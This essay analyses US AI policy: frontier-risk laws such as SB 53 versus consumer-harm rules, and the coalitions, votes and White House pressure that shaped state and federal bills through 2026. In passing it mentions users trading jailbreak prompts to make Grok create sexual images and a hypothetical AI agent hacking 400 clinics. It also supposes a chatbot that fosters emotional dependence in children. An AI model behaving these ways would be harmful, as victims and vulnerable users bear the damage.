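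Neil Chilson argues for relying on the outer levels in *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, his reply to Bullock about the June draft. Operators can add parental controls, different settings for children, and a procedure for directing users in crisis to help. These measures suit most duties in Idaho's law well, but they are weaker against a chatbot that has learned to foster dependence, since each reply may look harmless on its own.

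Just Security warns that states barred from regulating AI development would often have to treat "symptoms rather than causes". It also gives examples that are hard to classify as either development or deployment. A state might require bias audits of training data before a model's release, or an AI agent might adjust its own parameters while carrying out a customer's task, so that development and deployment happen at the same time.

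That is a good reason to be careful with a preemption clause built on the word "development". Such a clause matters less to a state that keeps its power over operators, because operators can press developers to change their models. If Idaho penalized companies whose chatbots simulated emotional dependence with children, those companies would look for models that didn't do it, and Northgate would have a commercial reason to retrain. This works only if operators can compare models, so some public testing of the models themselves would still help.

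### Fraud and hacking below the threshold

The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its report on internet crime in 2025. It received 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The losses averaged about $40,000 per complaint and made up about 4 percent of the nearly $21 billion that victims lost to all online crime. The FBI thinks its count could be too low, and victims often can't tell whether a criminal used AI, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

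The total is close to SB 53's figure of $1 billion, but that has no legal effect because the losses came from thousands of separate scams. Many presumably also used tools that are not frontier models, such as voice cloning software, and were run by human criminals.

Hacking shows how arbitrary the single-incident requirement can be. Assume that a criminal tells an agent built on Northgate's model to attack medical clinics, then leaves it to work without supervision. The agent breaks into 400 clinics and causes $3 million in damage at each, or $1.2 billion altogether. SB 53 also counts intangible property, so destroying records could qualify. A court would probably see a single incident, and therefore a catastrophe, if the agent got in through one faulty update to software that all the clinics use. But if it found a different weakness at each clinic over six months, a court might well see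 400 incidents and no catastrophe, even though the clinics and their patients would be no better off.

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have treated both attacks alike, because it covered a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as a "single incident". MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes that draft, which set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people. Legislators later removed the words "scheme, or course of conduct" and lowered the threshold, so the final act covers smaller disasters but not long campaigns.

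Consumer harm laws, meaning rules on deepfakes, discrimination and disclosure, do little about either crime. A victim has to rely on ordinary criminal and fraud law, which mainly targets the criminal, who may be abroad. The frontier rules help indirectly with hacking. A developer that trains its model to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks and watches for attacks, as xAI promises to do, will stop some small ones along with the large ones.

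Fraud gets less of this incidental protection. A false investment letter looks much like a genuine one, so a developer can't easily train a model to refuse to write it. The fourth kind of risk in xAI's framework, harmful manipulation, comes from the European code of practice and could include large-scale fraud. But the framework has a separate passage on precautions for each of the other three risks and none for manipulation.

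Several companies might stop a fraud cheaply at different stages. The company running a chatbot may notice an account writing 5,000 similar letters in a day, and a bank may notice a customer sending her savings to a new account. Both can act without changing the model. The bank's precautions also work when the criminal uses a model that nobody monitors.

### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computers and modify it. Once the model is released, its developer no longer controls the system and deployment levels, and fine-tuning a copy may also undo its safety training.

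| Level | Sexual images | Self-harm | Fraud and hacking | Control after an open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Keep abuse images out of training data; train refusals | Train against sycophancy | Train refusals of attacks | The developer keeps none over existing copies |
| System | Stricter instructions; filters on images | Filters on replies; crisis procedure | Detection of repeated misuse | Whoever runs the copy |
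| Deployment | Consent settings; limits on who can edit photographs | Age checks; breaks; parental controls | Identity checks; account bans | Whoever runs the copy |

SB 53 treats making a model available for copying or modification as deployment, so a frontier developer must publish its transparency report when it releases the weights. The release is also the developer's last chance to prevent misuse. It could not obey a later duty to monitor users or withdraw the model. Even revoking a customer's licence, as SB 942 requires when the customer removes the hidden marks from AI-made images, would not delete the customer's copy of the model.

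Open weights therefore strengthen the objection to separation in one respect, because preventing either kind of harm depends more on rules about how such a model is developed. They also show the limits of rules on large companies for both classes of harm. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to sexual deepfakes. For many, the only link was an old search result or a page advertising a tool. The researchers found live manipulated images of eight members, all women. Most of the harm was on small sites, often offshore, while the EU's strongest duties applied only to the largest platforms.

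Shultz and colleagues want the nudification ban to cover misuse of open-weight models, and they want app stores, payment providers, web hosts and domain registrars to have duties of care. This seems the most practical approach once copies of a model are in circulation. A payment company can't stop someone from making these images at home, but it can make it harder to run a business selling them. The remedy doesn't depend on computing thresholds, and it wouldn't help much against a terrorist who uses a downloaded model and sells nothing. The decision to release the weights matters far more for that risk.

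### Where separate rules can cope

Supporters of separation reply that officials can handle the overlap by sharing reports, and that legislators can keep both sets of rules in force with savings clauses. Combining the rules might do more harm. If every company with a chatbot had to write a catastrophe framework, so would firms like Tally, the 12-person hiring software vendor, which has no frontier model to assess. If frontier officials also had to handle every complaint about a fake image, they might have little time left for the risk of biological weapons, much as British financial regulators neglected the soundness of banks before 2008.

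The reply works well for Grok. SB 53 did not stop Bonta from using California's deepfake laws against a frontier developer, and Virginia did not need an AI statute. A federal frontier law with a clear savings clause would not block those cases. xAI would have duties under both classes of rules, as a chemical company does under both pollution and consumer law.

Shared reports would be useful because evidence about one kind of harm often bears on the other. Virginia alleges that users openly traded "jailbreak" prompts, which get around a chatbot's limits, and that xAI was slow to respond. xAI's frontier framework particularly emphasizes preventing jailbreaks. A frontier regulator would want to know about Virginia's allegation, since a company that can't stop people from using its chatbot to undress strangers in photos may also be unable to stop them from using it to learn about nerve agents.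 Both frontier and consumer regulators would also want to know the size of the company's safety team.

California has part of a system for referring complaints between regulators. Its Office of Emergency Services must give the public a way to report critical safety incidents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Few people will know the legal definition of such an incident, so the office will probably also receive complaints about deepfakes and disturbing chatbots. It could send those to the Attorney General, who could send back anything that suggests a wider safety failure, and neither office would need new powers over the other's subject.

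### Widespread harm below the threshold

Sharing information between regulators helps only if one of them has it. Federal law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse images they know about to the CyberTipline, the national reporting system for child exploitation. That duty did not cover Grok's sexual images of adults, and it exists to catch offenders, not to warn an AI regulator about a faulty product. The Virginia and Oregon lawsuits draw heavily on journalists' investigations. A frontier regulator would have received no report because the images were not a catastrophe. A consumer regulator could have waited for complaints, but each victim would have seen only her own picture. The reply that regulators can share information therefore fails here, for the same reason it fails when a chatbot fault harms hundreds of users one at a time.

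Putting the words "scheme, or course of conduct" back into SB 53 would close only part of this gap. It would help with the agent that attacks 400 clinics, because one criminal planned the campaign. It would not help with Grok, because its users mostly acted separately and the victims were linked by the product's design. Humiliation is also not property damage.

A better rule would require a report when one weakness in a model or product has harmed many people, even if the incidents are otherwise unrelated. A state might set the trigger at 1,000 people in a year and apply the duty only to services with more than a million monthly users, the threshold California already uses in SB 942. Tally would not have to report. Grok might have reached the trigger within days. The company would report to the consumer regulator, which would share the report with the frontier office if the same safeguard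 also protected against catastrophic misuse. This duty would be much less demanding than a safety framework, and no one would have to classify the harm first.

The FRONTIER Act defines incident reporting broadly, and a developer could read the definition as barring states from requiring these reports. Unless Congress narrowed the definition, it could block such a rule by accident.

Fraud would remain the hardest harm to count. xAI could see that Grok had made an indecent picture, but a company whose model writes a convincing scam letter rarely learns that the reader lost her savings. The FBI hears from the victim but usually doesn't know which model the criminal used. Developers could report accounts they have banned for fraud, and investigators could try to match them to complaints, but this wouldn't cover fraud committed with a downloaded model.

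## Political coalitions behind each class

The groups that can deliver the most legislative votes for AI rules care mainly about consumer harms, especially harms to children. Catastrophic risk has fewer and more specialized advocates. Politicians have therefore tried to combine the two causes, while opponents have tried to separate them.

### Who supports and opposes each class

AI safety groups campaign mainly for frontier rules, but they often present these rules as child protection too. According to StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026), Andrew Doris, an analyst at the Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, told a state advisory council in Tennessee in April 2026 that a bill on frontier developers and chatbots fell within the White House's exceptions for child safety.

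Some parents support frontier rules for similar reasons. Jennie DeSerio blames TikTok's recommendations for her son Mason's suicide in 2022. She and eight other parents wrote to Utah's leaders supporting a bill on frontier developers, as Deseret News' *Trump White House pressures Utah lawmakers to back off AI transparency law* (2026) reports.

Artists mostly want control over copies of their voices and faces. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, often speaks for them. In *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children*, from her office, she cites her state's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI imitations. Performers have also occasionally joined the frontier debate. SAG-AFTRA, the union for film and television actors, urged Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047 in 2024.

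AI companies are divided over state regulation. The proposed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the moratorium, and the company endorsed SB 53. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were early funders of Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, while Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports AI safeguards.

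| Group | Frontier safety rules | Consumer harm rules |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety groups | Their main cause | Support child protection, sometimes in the same bill |
| Parents of harmed children | Some supported Utah's combined bill | Their main cause |
| Artists | SAG-AFTRA supported SB 1047 | Want control over their voices and likenesses |
| Anthropic | Endorsed SB 53 | Opposed a moratorium that covered most AI laws |
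| Microsoft and Meta | Wanted the moratorium | Wanted the moratorium |
| White House | Opposes state rules | Says it will spare child safety laws, but opposes some others |

Discrimination laws have narrower political support than child safety laws. Civil rights groups support them, but Trump's December 2025 order singled out Colorado's law. A politician who wants conservative votes for an AI bill therefore has good reason to include protections for children and leave out rules on hiring software.

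### The 99–1 vote

The proposed moratorium on state AI laws united an unusually wide range of opponents. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, suggested it in May 2025, and Republicans put a ten-year version into Trump's budget bill. The Senate's text would have made states choose between enforcing their AI laws and receiving federal broadband money.

Seventeen Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress opposed the AI moratorium in the budget reconciliation bill, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The statement describes the campaign led by Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's top Democrat.

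Blackburn nearly saved the moratorium, though she had objected that it would undermine state laws on child safety and privacy. She and Cruz agreed to cut it to five years and exempt certain state laws, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*. Cantwell replied that the compromise "does nothing to protect kids or consumers", as quoted in IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day after making it and sponsored the amendment to remove the moratorium.

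The Senate adopted that amendment early on July 1, 2025. Even Cruz voted for it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against it, according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*. Fewer senators objected to preemption than the margin suggests, because supporters of the moratorium had little to gain by opposing the amendment once the compromise had collapsed.

The senators explained the vote mainly by citing consumer harms. Cantwell mentioned robocalls and deepfakes, and Blackburn mentioned children and musicians. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, said the vote showed that Congress "will not sell out our kids", according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). The moratorium would also have blocked state frontier safety laws, though no state had enacted one yet. Without the campaign over children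 and deepfakes, California might not have been able to enforce SB 53, which Newsom signed less than three months later.

### Utah's combined bill

In 2026 Utah legislators considered HB 286, a bill sponsored by the Republican Doug Fiefia that deliberately joined the two causes. It would have required frontier developers to publish public safety plans and child protection plans and to report safety incidents to the state's AI office, with penalties of up to $3 million.

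Fiefia argued for the bill with the story of Adam, a teenager who died by suicide after using a chatbot. In a floor debate reported by UPR (2026), a public radio network, Fiefia said the chatbot's developer had released it early and had not followed its own safety protocols.

On February 12 the White House sent Utah's leaders a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), that called the bill "unfixable". White House officials had already spoken to Fiefia several times without offering any change that would satisfy them, according to a source in Axios' *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* (2026).

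The memo angered conservatives who had relied on the administration's promise to leave child safety laws alone. The Institute for Family Studies' *The White House is wrong* (2026) accused the administration of having "abruptly reneged" on a compromise with Republican state legislators. The memo also gave AI safety advocates a popular argument. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House Pressures Utah to Drop Kids AI Safety Bill*, the group's president, Brad Carson, said that legislators trying to protect young people deserved better than a "one-line note".

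Utah's House set the bill aside without a final vote. Speaker Mike Schultz told the Deseret News that it "went well beyond protecting kids". Legislative leaders instead supported HB 438, another Fiefia bill, which would bar chatbots from encouraging self-harm and require referrals to crisis services. Combining frontier rules with child safety rules did not protect the frontier rules, because leaders could support the popular part in a separate bill.

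### Tennessee and Missouri

Tennessee legislators made the same cut within a single bill. Republican state senator Ken Yager's SB 2171 originally covered both catastrophic risks and children's use of chatbots. On April 7, Yager told a committee that he had amended it at the White House's suggestion after a call that morning. Axios' *White House leans on GOP states over AI rules* (2026) quotes him as saying the bill would now regulate "only chatbots". A Nebraska senator's frontier bill was narrowed in the same way.

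The new Tennessee text kept much of the method of a frontier law. According to the State of Tennessee's *Tracked and Passed Legislation* (2026), chatbot companies with at least $25 million in revenue would have had to publish and follow a child safety plan, assess the risks to children before adding a new model to a chatbot, and report incidents within 15 days. These duties would have applied to chatbots with at least a million monthly users. So the White House apparently objected to state rules aimed at frontier developers, not to published plans or incident reports as such.

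The Tennessee House adopted the rewritten text 92–1 on April 16. The bill got no further than a first reading in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026). Dropping the frontier rules was therefore not enough to turn the child safety rules into law.

Some in the technology industry had opposed both parts. In testimony for the trade group NetChoice, Bos (2026) argued that the frontier duties regulated AI development, which the White House wanted to leave to the federal government. Bos also objected that the chatbot duties burdened lawful conversations, so separating the classes would not have satisfied NetChoice.

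In Missouri, lawmakers disagreed over whether an AI bill that had little to do with frontier safety would lose the state federal money. Joe Nicola, a Republican state senator, wanted the law to specify that a person or organization is always liable for harm caused by an AI system. Two fellow Republicans warned that this could cost the state nearly $900 million in federal broadband funds, and one read Trump's entire December order aloud on the floor. The bill stalled, according to the Missouri Independent's *Missouri AI regulations stall as lawmakers fear loss of rural broadband funds* (2026).

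An amendment to require age checks for chatbots was better received. Senator Mary Elizabeth Coleman supported it despite "real, deep concerns" about the rest of the bill. *White House Strong-Arms 2 More States on AI* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Nicola called the White House himself and was told that his bill was too broad and some of its penalties too steep. He was soon working on an eleventh version.

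Missouri's experience suggests that the political line runs between child safety and most other AI rules, rather than between frontier safety and consumer harm. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* found that child safety measures were advancing while broader ones stalled. But including child safety measures does not always protect a bill from opposition. The White House also contacted the speaker of Florida's House about opposing Governor Ron DeSantis's AI bill, which included protections for minors.

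### The June offer

In June 2026 the White House tried to use the popularity of child safety to get preemption through Congress. It would support several online safety bills in exchange for overriding some state AI laws, according to Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* (2026). Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium a year earlier, led the negotiations.

The package had three main parts for Congress. The Kids Online Safety Act would require platforms to take reasonable steps against harms from features such as endless scrolling. The NO FAKES Act would protect people against unauthorized digital copies of themselves. A third measure would require age verification. In return, the package would block state AI regulation for three years, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*. Blackburn's spokesperson said the package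 would not preempt every law on AI or child safety.

This deal traded the two classes of rules against each other as much as it combined them. Children's advocates and artists would gain federal protections, while supporters of state frontier laws might lose SB 53 and its equivalents. This could divide the coalition that defeated the moratorium. In *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats*, Mitchell (2026) quotes a conservative leader who called the deal the White House's "last shot" at winning over part of "the populist AI revolt".

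The offer also attracted new opponents. Child safety groups were uncomfortable with preempting state laws, and White House officials disagreed about how many to preempt, according to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026). House Republicans had their own child safety bill, which left out the duty to take reasonable steps against harmful design. Free speech groups objected to the online safety bills themselves. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that preemption on these terms would be a "Pyrrhic victory".

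Supporters of preemption had reason to want a separate bill too. ITIF's *Congress Should Divide and Conquer on AI, Deepfakes, and Children’s Safety* (2026), a statement from a technology think tank, argued that combining the subjects "could sabotage the ongoing debate" on each. ITIF wanted Congress to pass preemption by itself and keep working on the other bills. Technology companies would then get what they wanted before children's advocates did, leaving the advocates with less to bargain with.

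Congress had not enacted the package by early December. The White House may have hurt the package's chances by intervening in Tennessee and Missouri, the home states of Blackburn and Senator Josh Hawley, whose support it needed. A person involved in the Tennessee bill told Mitchell that this had "sabotaged a lot of negotiation".

### The Senate's frontier talks

In September, Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar discussed a narrower bill, limited to the most advanced models. Developers would have a "duty of care" to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The federal government could block an unsafe model, and the company could challenge that decision in court, as Rozen (2026) reports in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The Commerce Secretary could also ask a developer to prove that it was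 taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

This went further in some respects than the state frontier laws, which contain no such duty. The bill would also have blocked state laws on certain risks, such as AI help with biological or nuclear weapons. State rules on chatbots or hiring would presumably have survived.

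The negotiators disagreed about how much the bill should do. Cruz described its subject as "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Klobuchar wanted developers to test their models with government experts. Cantwell wanted mandatory testing at the national laboratories, covering cyberattacks as well as weapons. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reports that Cantwell's public criticism suggested the bill would be hard to pass. Trump also remained opposed to regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

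Congress had little time to settle these differences before the November 3 elections, with one week left in session for the House and about three for the Senate. By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until the session after the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

The end of the talks doesn't mean that a narrow frontier bill can't pass. They ended before senators voted on anything, and the shortage of time would have hurt a larger bill at least as much. But limiting the subject did not remove the hardest disagreements, over how strict the rules should be and what power states would lose.

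### Whether to combine the causes

A separate bill for frontier rules is simpler and gives free speech groups and small software companies little reason to object. But it leaves out the child safety rules that might persuade undecided legislators to vote for it.

Suppose a frontier bill has 55 supporters in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to end debate. Adding online protections for children wins over ten senators but loses four who consider them censorship, for a total of 61. Adding broad preemption of state laws then wins over five senators who side with the technology industry but loses 12 who want to protect those laws, leaving the bill with 54 votes, one fewer than it started with.

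These invented numbers illustrate why a package's content matters more than its size. Including child safety provisions seems to gain more support than it loses in many state legislatures. Broad preemption gives companies a reason to accept regulation but alienates the state officials and parents who opposed the moratorium.

The state results are some evidence for keeping frontier bills separate, but each state's politics may explain them better than the design of its bill. California, New York and Illinois all enacted frontier laws that were not tied to child protection, while the combined bills in Utah and Tennessee failed. Democratic governors signed all three acts, whereas Republicans controlled the legislatures in Utah and Tennessee, where the White House had more influence. Connecticut, which also has a Democratic governor, enacted protections for frontier whistleblowers in the same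 act as its chatbot rules.

For consumer advocates, the danger of a separate frontier deal depends on which state laws it preempts. Technology companies want relief from state laws, so other groups can demand concessions in exchange for preemption. If Congress preempted only state rules on catastrophic risk, companies would still want relief from state chatbot and hiring laws, and consumer advocates could demand strong federal protections in return. If Congress also preempted the chatbot and hiring laws, the advocates would lose their best leverage.

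### Competition for attention

Some critics of frontier safety campaigns worry that talk of catastrophe distracts people from harms that are already happening. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. The participants lived in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a Swiss research network.

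Researchers showed groups of participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits, then compared how worried each group was about different risks. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophes but no less concerned about current harms. Overall, people were much more worried about immediate risks.

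The experiments averaged 3,600 people each, so the researchers would probably have noticed a large distraction effect. The results count against the simplest form of the worry, in which each person has a fixed amount of concern to divide between risks. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that people should generally assume such claims of distraction are false.

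But the experiments measured people's concern after they read a few headlines, which may not predict how they would vote or donate after years of campaigning. They also didn't measure effects inside institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, notes that the experiments leave open whether a focus on catastrophic risk draws funding, expertise and regulators' attention away from current harms.

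The two causes clearly do compete for time in Congress. In September, a week of House debate on frontier models would have used up all the time left before the election, leaving none for children's online safety. A combined bill might save floor time but would take longer to negotiate.

A campaign can also use one harm to build support for rules on another. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argues that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health than about extinction. Fiefia did something similar when he used a teenager's death to argue for frontier safety plans. But the test measured concern, so it doesn't show that such messages would increase support for a particular law.

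### What the Utah polls found

Two polls from Utah in early 2026 asked about both kinds of rule. In one, a January poll by Public Opinion Strategies that the Deseret News obtained, more than 90 percent of voters supported every component of HB 286, and around 80 percent did so strongly. These components included risk assessments and whistleblower protections as well as child protection plans, so the frontier parts were apparently popular on their own.

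The Sutherland Institute, a Utah think tank, found that 87 percent of voters wanted some or heavy regulation of AI businesses. It also found that 80 percent thought parents were primarily responsible for monitoring a child's use of AI, compared with 8 percent who chose technology companies and 3 percent the state government. These answers are compatible, because a parent can accept responsibility for supervising a child and still want companies to make safer products.

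Polls like these are weak evidence of how voters would choose between competing priorities. Almost anyone will support a safety plan if the question doesn't mention its downsides. Utah's leaders dropped HB 286 despite its support, perhaps because they expected few voters to punish them for it and took the White House's opposition more seriously. One conservative state also doesn't represent the whole country.

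### The November midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign, but that the election may still lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale. These are everyday harms, so the new members may feel more pressure to act on them than on catastrophic risk.

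Frontier safety advocates also had reason to be pleased. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well, though AI did not seem to decide many races. Politicians may now be less afraid that the industry will run expensive attacks against them if they support AI safety rules.

The Democrats who have worked most on AI mostly want federal frontier rules that leave states free to go further. Lori Trahan's November revision takes this approach, and so does the SAFE AI Act, which Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer outlined with the Republican Celeste Maloy. Cantwell, who is in line to lead the Senate Commerce Committee, has defended state consumer laws since the moratorium fight and wants stricter testing of frontier models than Cruz proposed.

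Democrats will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each house. Trump has demanded a single national standard, which a federal floor would not provide. Democrats could offer him a ceiling limited to catastrophic risk in exchange for strong federal duties, and keep state consumer laws out of the deal. That would resemble the September talks, but with Cantwell in a stronger position to insist on mandatory testing.
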